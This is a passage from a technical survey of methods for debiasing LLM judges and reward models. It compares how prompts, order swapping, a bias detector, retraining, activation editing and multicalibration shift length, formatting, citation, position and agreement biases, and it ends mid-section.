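To see whether a correction moved a bias elsewhere, a team has to measure several biases in the same judge before and after applying it. A cross-bias table has a row for each correction and a column for each bias, and each cell shows how much that bias changed. If a prompt warns a judge about long answers, the length column shows the on-target effect and the rest of the row shows the off-target effects. Displacement would appear as a weaker preference for length and a stronger preference for some other feature.

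The bias scores in the table need signs, because a judge whose length score changes from −0.12 to +0.12 is as biased as before but now favors long answers instead of short ones. The table also needs a column for accuracy on pairs with a real difference in quality, because a judge that calls every pair a tie shows no bias in any other column.

Prompts, order swaps and external detectors leave the judge's parameters unchanged, so a team can run the same judge with and without them on any number of tests. Published tables are still missing many of these comparisons.

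### Step-by-step reasoning and rubrics

*Judging the Judges* has the fullest table, which covers nine strategies, including the plain prompt, on five judges. One strategy makes the judge reason step by step before its verdict. Another makes it score both answers on a rubric of five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning. Others swap the order of the answers or take a vote among several runs or models. The "combined" strategy uses step-by-step reasoning and the rubric with the answers in both orders.

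The study measured markdown bias by presenting the same content in markdown and in plain prose, in both orders, for 50 questions. It measured length bias with 50 pairs, each containing a short answer and a version padded by a language model. The short answers averaged 64 words and the padded versions 178. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a preference for markdown or for the longer answer. A dash in the table means the paper gives no figure.

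| Judge | Markdown, plain prompt | Markdown, reasoning | Markdown, combined | Length, plain prompt | Length, reasoning | Length, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.60 | +0.74 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +0.49 | +0.73 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | – | +0.35 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | – | – | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
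| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | – | – | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

Claude's row appears to show displacement. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude's preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49, and its slight preference for short answers became a slight preference for long ones. But the 0.18 change in its length score was measured on only 50 pairs, so it could be due to chance.

GPT-4o's row suggests another explanation, that reasoning may make judges give more credit for length whatever happens to their preference for markdown. GPT-4o had almost no preference for markdown to lose, yet its length score rose by 0.30, more than any other judge's. Across the five judges, the length score rose by 0.12 on average. The average is more convincing than one judge's result, but all five judges saw the same 50 pairs, so a quirk of those pairs could have affected every judge. For example, in 16 pairs the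 "padded" version was shorter than the original, so a preference for the longer answer there was a preference for the original.

The combined strategy, which also includes step-by-step reasoning, left Claude's markdown preference at 0.73 but raised its agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary pairs, from 58.0 to 69.5 percent. A team that measured only agreement would think it had debiased Claude, although neither bias shrank.

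There is little sign of overcorrection. The study cut 25 long answers to about 40 percent of their length and paired each with the complete version. With the plain prompt, reasoning or the combined strategy, every judge preferred the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time.

The paper's summary chart averages the size of each bias over four judges and ignores its sign, which can hide a change of direction. By that measure, reasoning increased length bias by only 0.045, because Claude's change from −0.12 to +0.06 counts as an improvement. With the signs kept, the average rose by 0.125. Averaging over topics can also hide opposite biases. GPT-4o's small markdown score of +0.10 combines +0.40 on factual questions with −0.45 on creative writing.

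The position column is probably the least informative. The study measured position bias by showing each judge two identical answers, and no judge scored above 0.04. A judge can easily notice that two answers are identical and call a tie. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) ran a similar test in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, and both of their judges called a tie in all 1,600 comparisons. But the order of the answers affected those same judges when one of the two answers had citations.

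### Order swaps and ties

Order swapping seems to lower judges' scores substantially on LLMBar, the set in which most wrong answers look attractive. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o's score fell from 73.4 to 62.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5 to 76.0 and Llama's from 66.5 to 60.0. The paper recommends against swapping on such sets.

Much of this loss comes from the scoring. When the two orders produce different verdicts, the strategy returns a tie, which always counts as a mistake because LLMBar has no ties among its labels. Suppose GPT-4o is right 73.4 percent of the time, averaged over both orders, and its verdict changes with the order in 22.2 percent of the pairs. In each of those pairs it is right once and wrong once, so the pair counts as half correct in the average but as wrong under the tie rule. The score falls by 11.1 points to exactly 62.3, although GPT-4o's individual verdicts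 are as good as before. A rate of 22 percent is plausible, since GPT-4o with order swapping called ties on 21 percent of the MT-Bench pairs.

The same behavior improves scores on MT-Bench, because 24 percent of its human labels are ties. Swapping raised GPT-4o's agreement there from 65.0 to 66.5 percent. The measured effect of order swapping therefore differs between the two benchmarks partly because they treat ties differently.

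The scoring can also exaggerate gains. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's LLMBar score from 74.0 to 87.0 percent. On MT-Bench, it cut Claude's ties from 98 to 14 out of 400. If Claude's tie rate on LLMBar fell by the same 21 points, random guesses on the pairs it no longer called ties would have added about 10 points alone. A comparison of strategies should report ties separately, or report a second score that gives them half credit alongside the strict score.

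The paper's tables are more reliable than its text. Besides the conflicting counts of significant results, the text reports a loss of up to 13 points from swapping, while the largest loss in the table is 11.1. Three of the five judges prefer longer answers on the padded pairs, although one of the paper's main claims is that all five prefer shorter ones. Of the 419 LLMBar pairs, 100 are natural, but the paper describes them all as adversarial, so its sample of 200 may include both kinds.

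### An external bias detector

The Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD) from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* receives the question, the answers, the judge's verdict, the judge's name and the definitions of four biases. It generates an analysis that ends with a yes or no on whether the verdict is biased. If yes, the judge receives the analysis and produces a verdict again. This repeats until RBD outputs no or a set number of rounds has passed.

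To train RBD, the researchers took questions with known right answers and made a biased version of each pair or set of options:

- For verbosity, they cut the right answer to a mathematics problem from a worked solution of about 103 tokens to the bare result, and kept a wrong solution of about 139 tokens.
- For position, they swapped the two answers.
- For the bandwagon effect, they added a claim that 90 percent of people preferred the wrong answer.
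- For sentiment, GPT-4o rewrote the right option in a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong ones in a cheerful tone.

A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right on the original version and wrong on the biased one. A teacher model then wrote analyses of the verdicts, and the researchers trained RBD on about 1,670 analyses that reached the correct conclusion.

RBD-8B, the version with 8 billion parameters, helped all eight judges in the original tests. Their accuracy rose by an average of 37.2 points on the biased verbosity pairs, 9.9 on the bandwagon test and 8.5 on the sentiment test. A written warning raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the verbosity pairs only from 56.2 to 57.6 percent, while RBD-8B raised it to 94.0 percent.

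The verbosity gain is hard to interpret because the right answer in this test is always the short one. For comparison, the researchers also trained a detector only on yes-or-no labels and found that it learned to treat short answers as correct.

One result suggests that RBD may have a similar problem, even though its training used written analyses. With RBD-8B, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 92.0 percent of the biased pairs but on both versions of a pair only 44.0 percent of the time. It was therefore right on at most 52 percent of the original pairs, where the correct answer came with a full solution. An answer should not be easier to check without its solution than with it. Either RBD solved the problems and passed on the answers, or its feedback pushed Llama toward short answers. A test set in which the short answer is sometimes wrong would distinguish between these explanations.

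### RBD on seven biases

Yin and colleagues tested RBD-8B on three newer judges, using the four original bias tests and three new ones. In the new tests, a language model added invented citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting to wrong answers, and made the right answers plain or hesitant. Every test used the same correction, RBD-8B, so the results fill a complete row of the cross-bias table for each judge. Each entry is the percentage-point change from the plain prompt in accuracy or, for position bias, in how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

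| Test | Included in RBD's training | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Yes | +3.8 | +2.2 | +13.0 |
| Position | Yes | −5.4 | −3.8 | −23.3 |
| Bandwagon | Yes | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Sentiment | Yes | +1.2 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Authority | No | +2.4 | +6.4 | +10.8 |
| Confidence | No | 0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Formatting | No | −2.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 |

The largest change is Gemma's drop on the position test. Position is one of the four biases RBD is supposed to correct, so this is a failure on a target bias. RBD receives the answers in only one order, so it has to infer what the judge's verdict would have been in the other. If its feedback reversed about 22 percent of Gemma's verdicts at random, agreement between the orders would fall by this much. A new preference for one position could have the same effect, and Yin and colleagues do not report how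 often each position won.

In RBD's original tests, by contrast, consistency on the position test improved for all eight judges. Those tests counted a pair as consistent only if both verdicts matched the human label, and the judges initially scored between 35 and 60 percent. Yin and colleagues' judges were already consistent on at least 80 percent of pairs, so feedback had fewer inconsistent verdicts to correct and could disrupt more consistent ones.

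Accuracy fell in five of the nine cases on biases that RBD had not trained on, including all three formatting cases. The formatting losses are consistent with displacement, in which a judge corrected for length favors formatted answers more, but they amount to only 6 to 13 verdicts out of 500 for each judge. Claude had 97.6 percent of its formatting verdicts right before the correction, so almost any reversal would be a mistake. If feedback reversed 3 percent of its verdicts at random, Claude's score would fall to 94.7, close to the actual 95.0. Random reversals could explain the formatting losses but not the whole row, because they would have lowered the verbosity and authority scores too.

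### Warnings and self-critique

Yin and colleagues also tried two corrections that need no extra model. They added a warning about a particular bias to the prompt, and they had the judge critique its own first verdict.

The warning worked best against invented citations. It raised Gemma's accuracy on the authority test from 51.0 to 74.8 percent, gpt-oss's from 71.2 to 82.8 and Claude's from 78.8 to 90.6. It did little against verbosity, where Claude gained 1.2 points and the other two judges lost up to one point. Formatting scores fell slightly for all three judges, even though the prompt warned them about formatting.

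Self-critique raised agreement in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss on position, where agreement fell from 80.0 to 78.2 percent. On verbosity, Gemma's agreement rose from 76.4 to 91.6 percent. Self-critique was weaker on citations because the judge often identified a citation as invented and a claim as false, yet still reported no bias in its verdict. Of the 106 mistakes Claude made on the authority test, self-critique fixed 28 and the warning fixed 62.

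Each of the seven columns in these results uses a different correction, so together they are not a full cross-bias table. The authority score comes from a prompt that warns about authority, the formatting score from one that warns about formatting, and so on. A full table would combine seven warnings with seven tests, giving 49 cells for each judge, and the study fills only the seven in which the warning matches the test. These results therefore don't show whether a warning about citations makes a judge more sensitive to confidence or formatting.

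Two versions of self-critique have results in every column of the table, but only for Claude Opus 4.6. One asks the judge to look for "any systematic bias" without naming a type. The other defines all seven biases without saying which one is being tested. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for position bias, where it again shows how often the verdicts agreed.

| Test | Plain prompt | Critique for any bias | Critique with all seven definitions |
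|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 94.0 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Position | 87.4 | 93.2 | 90.2 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Authority | 78.8 | 80.8 | 84.4 |
| Confidence | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

No score falls by more than a point, which is less than the variation between repeated measurements in the paper. Its tables give 91.2, 91.8 and 92.6 percent for the critique that names position bias. This result is the best evidence here for a correction that doesn't simply trade one bias for another, but it comes from a single strong judge with little room to get worse on several tests.

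Except for the position test, all of these tests, including the three new ones, put the attractive feature only on the wrong answer, so they can't show overcorrection. On the authority test, for example, the right answer never has a citation, so a judge that had begun to distrust all citations would make no new mistakes. Yin and colleagues say that self-critique did not overcorrect on this test because it did not turn right verdicts into wrong ones, but that result doesn't rule out overcorrection. Detecting it would require mirrored pairs in which the right answer has the citation.

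### Telling a judge to ignore citations

A correction can also remove a bias by making the judge call ties. Zhao and colleagues studied this with questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. In 200 pairs, the two answers had the same content, but one also displayed source titles and quoted passages. A tie was therefore the right verdict. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9 percent and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2 percent. With the strictest prompt against citations, all three judges called a tie every time, so the prompt did not make them penalize citations on these pairs.

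Another 100 pairs had a real but moderate difference in quality. Both answers reached the right conclusion, but the plain one gave every supporting step and the one with citations left a step out. In one pair, the question was where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers gave Coahuila, Mexico, but only the plain one included the evidence connecting the people there to the Black Seminoles. Two annotators agreed on every pair, preferring the plain answer in 91 and calling a tie in the other nine.

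Zhao and colleagues ran these pairs with five prompts of increasing strictness:

- Level 0 asks which answer is better.
- Level 1 adds that the judge should not prefer an answer merely because it looks well sourced.
- Level 2 tells it to ignore citation formatting, length and polish unless they affect correctness or necessary information.
- Level 3 tells it to judge correctness first, and to use completeness of support or specific reasoning as a tiebreaker.
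- Level 4 tells it to call a tie if the final answers match, even if one is better supported.

The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer, in percent. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 11.0 |
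| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 25.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |

The collapse at level 4 is mostly the judge following instructions, because the prompt requires a tie on these pairs. Level 3 is better evidence of damage because its prompt explicitly allows the judge to prefer the better-supported answer, yet Claude called ties in 28.5 percent of comparisons and Gemma in 57.0 percent. Zhao and colleagues call this a loss of resolution, meaning that the judge can no longer detect a difference it used to detect.

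The ties do not reflect real uncertainty about which answer is better. At level 3, Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 pairs, and the annotators had called a tie on only five of those. DeepSeek did so on 33 pairs, and the annotators had called a tie on five of them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 pairs in which the plain answer was only slightly more specific, and annotators usually called a tie. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse answer with citations in 50.5 percent of these comparisons, DeepSeek in 24.5 percent and Claude in 10.0 percent. The mildest warning, level 1, reduced all three rates to zero, so stricter prompts could not lower them further. At level 1, the judges still chose the better answer at least 96.5 percent of the time on the moderate pairs.

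The resolution a judge loses also depends on the questions. At level 3, DeepSeek chose the better answer in 46 percent of 50 pairs about company finances, compared with 79.0 percent on HotpotQA. Claude did better on the finance pairs, at 94 percent, than on HotpotQA, at 71.5 percent.

Zhao and colleagues restored the judges' ability to tell better answers from worse ones by splitting the task into two calls. In the first, the judge reduces each answer to fixed fields, such as its conclusion, supporting facts and missing support, and leaves out the citations. In the second, it compares the fields. All five judges then chose the better answer in at least 96.5 percent of comparisons, at five to six times the cost. The first call may already settle the verdict, because the judge has to find the fault that makes one answer worse in order to fill in the field for missing support.

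This study provides two columns for the cross-bias table, one for citations and one for moderate differences in quality. It does not show how the prompts changed preferences for length or polish, although three of the prompts also tell the judge to ignore these features.

### Refitting a judge's priorities

Cao and colleagues corrected LLM judges by changing only how their observations were combined into a verdict. Each judge compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. A logistic regression then learned the weights that best reproduced a dataset's labels, and the weighted attributes replaced the judge's own overall verdict. Averaged over 21 judges and 17 datasets, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent. Excluding the RM-Bench dataset, the gain was 4.0 points.

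The correction differs for each dataset because each has its own weights. If a judge improves on RM-Bench and gets worse on JudgeBench, the two changes come from separate sets of weights, and no bias has moved from one dataset to the other. A loss on JudgeBench could be overfitting, since the regression fit 87 weights to only 463 training pairs there.

The same data could fill a large cross-bias table. The judges' attribute comparisons already exist for all 17 datasets, so someone could apply the weights learned on RM-Bench to the other 16 without running any judge again. Some of these transfers would probably do harm. The more verbose answer tends to win in Nectar, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, but tends to lose in another dataset, so weights that suit one would push the judge in the wrong direction on the other.

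Cao and colleagues also gave judges a written rubric with the six most important attributes. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose from 63.8 to 66.8 percent, but its own weights moved further from the target weights, with similarity falling from 58.9 to 54.2 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. To test directly for off-target effects of such a prompt, they propose repeating the attribute comparisons under the new prompt and counting changes in attributes that it does not mention. They did not run this test.

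### Displacement or other damage

The table shows how much of a cross-bias table each correction fills and the most likely explanation for what went wrong.

| Correction | Biases measured | What got worse | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, in *Judging the Judges* | Four | Preference for length | Side effect of reasoning, or chance |
| Order swapping, in *Judging the Judges* | Four | LLMBar scores | Ties counted as mistakes |
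| RBD-8B, tested by Yin and colleagues | Seven | Agreement between orders | Less stable verdicts |
| RBD-8B, tested by Yin and colleagues | Seven | Formatting accuracy | Reversed verdicts, or displacement |
| Warnings that name a bias, tested by Yin and colleagues | One for each warning | Unknown outside the target | – |
| Prompts against citations, tested by Zhao and colleagues | One, plus real quality differences | Choice of the better answer | Loss of resolution |
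| Refitted weights, tested by Cao and colleagues | No transfer between datasets | Unknown outside the target | – |

None of these results establishes displacement. The losses with RBD-8B on the formatting test are the best candidate, because they occurred in all three judges while verbosity scores improved. A test in which the right answer is formatted and the wrong one is plain could settle the question. On these pairs, the correction would raise a judge's accuracy if it had increased the judge's preference for formatting, but would lower it, as in the existing test, if it had only made the judge's verdicts less stable.

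## Before-and-after tests of retrained, edited and recalibrated judges

Retraining produces a new judge, unlike adding a prompt or a bias detector, and extra training can change the judge's biases regardless of what the new examples were meant to teach. A fair test therefore compares the retrained judge with a copy that went through the same training without the debiasing examples. Editing and recalibration don't require retraining. Editing removes a direction from the judge's internal activations, and recalibration adjusts its scores afterwards.

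### Retraining on counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to resist the biases that JudgeBiasBench measures. They started from an existing preference dataset, in which each instruction has a better and a worse answer, and added wrong answers. For biases such as length or authority, GPT-4o wrote a plausible answer with a subtle error and a lot of the target feature. For bandwagon remarks and answer order, the team changed the context, as in the benchmark. GPT-4o then checked whether the original better answer was still the best, and the team discarded the 11.9 percent of examples that failed. Two people reviewed 100 of the remaining examples and found that the better answer was still better in 96, but only 87 clearly contained the target feature.

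Reward models learn from these examples through a contrastive loss, which compares the better answer with all the wrong ones at once:

loss = −log[ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + Σ e^(s̃ᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the better answer, s⁻ the score of the original worse answer, and each s̃ᵢ the score of an added wrong answer. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how sensitive the loss is to score differences. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 2 to the better answer, 1 to the worse answer and 2 to a padded wrong answer. The loss is 0.76, and it would drop to 0.24 if the padded answer's score dropped to 1, so training pushes that score down.

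A prompted judge writes a verdict rather than producing a score that training could lower directly, so it learns through reinforcement learning. It first learns to imitate GPT-4o's written judgments, using 100 for each bias type. It then judges each training pair four times, earning 1 point for a correct verdict and losing half a point for a badly formatted reply. Training raises the probability of replies that earned more than the average of the four.

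The table compares this training with ordinary preference data and with OffsetBias, the training data of Park and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Training data | Right before the edit | Right after the edit | BSR | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Qwen2.5-7B | None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 | 45.8 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
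| | With OffsetBias | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 | 51.4 | 62.9 |
| | With counterexamples | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Reward model, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary pairs | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| | With OffsetBias | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 | 61.4 | 69.6 |
| | With counterexamples | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 58.3 | 71.3 |
| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary pairs | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 60.6 | 67.3 |
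| | With OffsetBias | 78.4 | 63.5 | 27.7 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| | With counterexamples | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 56.6 | 70.1 |

The counterexamples have a large effect even against the fair baseline, which is training on ordinary pairs alone. That baseline cut the prompted judge's BSR from 26.9 to 20.7 percent, and adding the counterexamples cut it to 10.8 percent. In the Qwen reward model, the data mattered much more than the loss. BSR was 14.4 percent with the counterexamples and a standard pairwise loss, but 30.4 percent with ordinary pairs and the contrastive loss.

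OffsetBias also pairs good answers with wrong ones that look attractive. According to Zhou and colleagues, its wrong answers contain general errors and don't target separate bias mechanisms. The two prompted judges are hard to compare because the OffsetBias version had no reinforcement learning, but the reward models allow a cleaner comparison. With the same pairwise loss, training on OffsetBias lowered the Qwen model's BSR from 33.3 to 29.6 percent, while training on the new counterexamples lowered it to 14.4 percent. But the new counterexamples cover the same list of biases as the test, while Park and colleagues built OffsetBias from a different list. Zhou and colleagues did not leave any bias type out of training, so their results don't show whether a judge learned to ignore surface features in general or only the listed ones.

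### Signs of overcorrection after retraining

After the edits, all 18 off-the-shelf judges that Zhou and colleagues tested got fewer pairs right, while the three judges trained on counterexamples got more right. Among those three, the Llama reward model's accuracy rose from 77.2 percent on the original pairs to 83.7 percent on the edited ones. Its BSR implies that it avoided about 60 percent of its original mistakes when the edits made the worse answer more attractive, compared with about 25 percent for the version trained on ordinary pairs.

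Overcorrection would produce this pattern, because most of the edits add the feature to the worse answer. The added training examples always put the feature in a wrong answer, which encourages a judge to penalize the feature. A more favorable explanation is that the benchmark's filter left edited pairs that are easier than the originals. Testing the judge on mirrored pairs would distinguish between the two explanations.

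The gender and race tests could already provide some evidence, because they put the identity cue on the better answer, whereas in training it appears in wrong answers. A judge that had learned to penalize the cue would do badly on these tests. But Zhou and colleagues report the trained judges' BSR only overall, not by bias type. Gender and race account for 624 of the 3,004 pairs used for reward models, so the Llama model's overall rate of 9.3 percent is consistent with a rate of up to 45 percent on those two tests if it made no new mistakes on the others.

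Results on general benchmarks are mixed. Agreement with the labels on RewardBench and RMB, another preference benchmark, changed by less than a point compared with ordinary training. Both reward models improved on RM-Bench, which is consistent with a weaker preference for style, though the paper doesn't give the easy and hard accuracies that could confirm this. On JudgeBench, where right and wrong answers have similar style and length, all three judges got worse, each judging 9 to 14 fewer of the 350 pairs correctly. Each drop could be chance, but the fact that all three judges got worse suggests some damage to their ability to find mistakes.

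More counterexamples didn't help the prompted judge. Its BSR was 10.8 percent with one counterexample pair for every four ordinary pairs, and 11.9 percent with equal numbers of each. Over the same range, its agreement with the labels on RMB fell from 60.7 to 53.2 percent.

### Removing a direction from the activations

The method in *One Bias After Another* edits a finished reward model and needs only a few hundred examples per dataset. It has four steps:

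1. Collect examples with and without the target feature. For length, the team took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each one at greater length.
2. Run the reward model on every example and record h, the list of activations in its last layer at the end of the text. The model computes its score from these numbers.
3. Subtract the average activations without the feature from the average with it, and scale the result to length one: p = (mean h⁺ − mean h⁻) / ‖mean h⁺ − mean h⁻‖.
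4. For each new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p before computing the score: h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component. To correct several biases together, the method first makes their directions perpendicular so that no component is subtracted twice.

In many reward models the score is a weighted sum of the activations, w·h. The edited score is then

w·h′ = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p).

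The edit therefore resembles the statistical adjustment described earlier. It subtracts an amount that grows with the answer's length as represented inside the model, but it doesn't require counting words or fitting a curve of reward against length.

The length test measures how often a reward model prefers a correct solution to a wrong one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the lengthened correct ones 477. A model without length bias should be equally accurate with the original and lengthened correct solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

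| Reward model | Short, before | Short, after | Long, before | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, cannot distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of about the same length. It scored 83.7 percent on long solutions because it preferred longer answers, and the score fell when the edit removed that preference.

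The four newer models have the opposite bias and penalize verbosity. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for it. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 points when the correct solution was long. The edit reduced this gap to 6.4 points and the gaps of the two Skywork-Qwen models to about 3, but reduced Skywork-Llama's only from 7.5 to 5.5. Overcorrection in training is a plausible cause, although the study did not test versions of these models trained on uncurated data. The Llama model that lengthened the solutions may also have added errors or clutter, which would justify part of the penalty.

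A correction fitted on mathematics may be wrong for other tasks. On RewardBench 2, a broader set that includes chat and safety, the AllenAI model's rewards already rose with length before the edit, and the edit increased the rank correlation from 0.369 to 0.441. The team thinks the edit eased a length penalty, as intended, but the increase could also mean that the model now favors long answers too much outside mathematics. The raw correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, because longer answers may be better on those tasks.

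### Uncertainty and position

The test for expressed uncertainty compared "The answer is 12" with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Before the edit, hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After the edit, the effect ranged from a 1.8-point loss to a 3.6-point gain, depending on the model.

The edit made the judge worse on some questions, which this average does not show. On mathematics questions that Skywork-Llama could answer, it always preferred the direct version of the correct answer before the edit, but afterward it preferred the hedged version in 40 percent of cases. By the study's standard, a judge that can answer the question should still favor the direct version. The edited model favors the direct version more often on questions it can answer than on those it can't, so it retains some of the useful distinction.

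An edit strength (α) that repairs one judge can remove useful information from another. In a related test, the team appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it could pick the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.386 at α = 1, then fell to almost zero at α = 1.5. The AllenAI model did best at α = 0.5, where its correlation rose from 0.271 to 0.332, but at α = 1 it fell to 0.102.

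Reward models see one answer at a time, so position here means the place of the correct option in a list inside the question. The team measured how much accuracy varied as the correct option moved from A to D. On mathematics, the standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 10.8 to 7.9 for the AllenAI model, and it stayed near 7.6 for Skywork-Llama. Much of the position bias in the newer models is thus residual.

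### Accuracy and unmeasured side effects

Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1 percent before the edits and 69.3 percent with all of them combined. The non-inferiority test, the one-sided form of an equivalence test, had a margin of five points. That is wide enough for the top model on the benchmark's leaderboard to drop to about fifth place and still pass. No model lost more than 1.9 points.

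Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so it doesn't reflect changes in the size of the difference. Combining the length, position and uncertainty edits shrank one Skywork model's average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.0. A smaller gap wouldn't affect a ranking, but it could matter in training that balances the reward against penalties.

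The larger omission is a table showing how each edit affects the other biases. For the length edit, the study reports length effects and general accuracy, but not whether the model became more sensitive to hedging, option position or agreement with the user. It also lacks cross-bias results for the uncertainty and position edits, and it reports no results for formatting, citations or flattery after any edit. The study found that rewards correlate weakly with how typical an answer's style is of particular language models, but it did not measure this again after each edit.

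Such side effects are easy to produce in the example of a judge with the score Q + 0.5L + 0.1F. Suppose length and formatting lie along perpendicular directions in the activations, and the lengthened training answers also have 0.6 units more formatting for each unit of length. The difference of means then points partly towards formatting. Removing it changes the score to

Q + 0.09L − 0.15F.

The judge keeps a small length bias and now penalizes formatting, which it used to favor slightly. A test with the same kind of lengthened answers would show no bias, because the two effects cancel (0.09 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0). Only a test that varies formatting separately would reveal the new penalty. The team has published its code and data, and filling in the missing cells for the biases it already measures would require no new training.

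### Agreement with the user

The same method fails on sycophancy, here meaning a preference for answers that agree with the user. The team added a remark such as "I think the answer is 12" to each question. The reward models favored a wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 percent of the time, even on questions they could answer without the remark.

The researchers then computed a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user and removed it. On one set of varied reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions (harmful agreement) fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But its agreement with users who were right when it was wrong on its own (helpful agreement) also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. On mathematics, the AllenAI model's harmful agreement rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent, and its helpful agreement fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent. Across five models and four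 datasets, whenever harmful agreement fell, helpful agreement fell too.

The activations suggest that this happens because the models represent agreement with a wrong user in much the same way as agreement with a right one, so removing one also removes the other. In the four newer models, a simple classifier could separate long from short answers almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.996, where 0.5 is chance. Its scores for separating the two kinds of agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.77. A smaller edit can't fix this form of overcorrection, because part of the preference for agreement is legitimate.

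### Multicalibration

Recalibration uses human labels to correct a judge's stated confidence without changing the model. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often people agree with it. For example, among all comparisons where it is 70 percent confident in the first answer, people should prefer that answer 70 percent of the time. Multicalibration requires this match within many groups at once, such as comparisons where the first answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family.

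Let f(X) be the judge's confidence that the first answer in comparison X is better, and let Y be 1 if a person preferred it and 0 otherwise. Let g(X) be 1 if the comparison belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, and let I be a band of confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.8. The judge's bias on the group is its largest average error in any band:

bias_g = max over I of |E[Y − f(X) | g(X) = 1, f(X) in I]|.

The judge is multicalibrated if, for every group g and band I,

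|E[(Y − f(X)) · g(X) · 1{f(X) in I}]| ≤ ατ_g,

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is α, and τ_g = √E[g(X)f(X)(1 − f(X))] adjusts it for the random variation expected in the group.

Suppose that in 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons the first answer is longer and the judge is 70 percent confident in it, but people prefer it in only 600 of them. The bias in that band is 0.10. The left side of the second formula is 0.01, because the group and band cover a tenth of all comparisons. Recalibration would lower the judge's confidence in these cases to about 60 percent.

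This standard differs from the definition used so far, which counts a judge as biased if a surface feature changes its verdict when quality stays fixed. Under multicalibration, a judge that favors long answers exactly as much as people do has no length bias. If people like markdown and the judge ignores it, recalibration will make the judge favor markdown.

### CaLLM and its guarantee

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to prompted judges. The judge compares two answers once and states its confidence. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and CaLLM subtracts one list from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. Using human labels, an existing algorithm called MCGrad searches these numbers and the judge's confidence for groups in which the confidence is systematically wrong, and corrects it.

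The groups of interest are properties of the texts, whereas MCGrad sees only the representation. The paper's main theorem bounds the bias on any group g, including one nobody has named:

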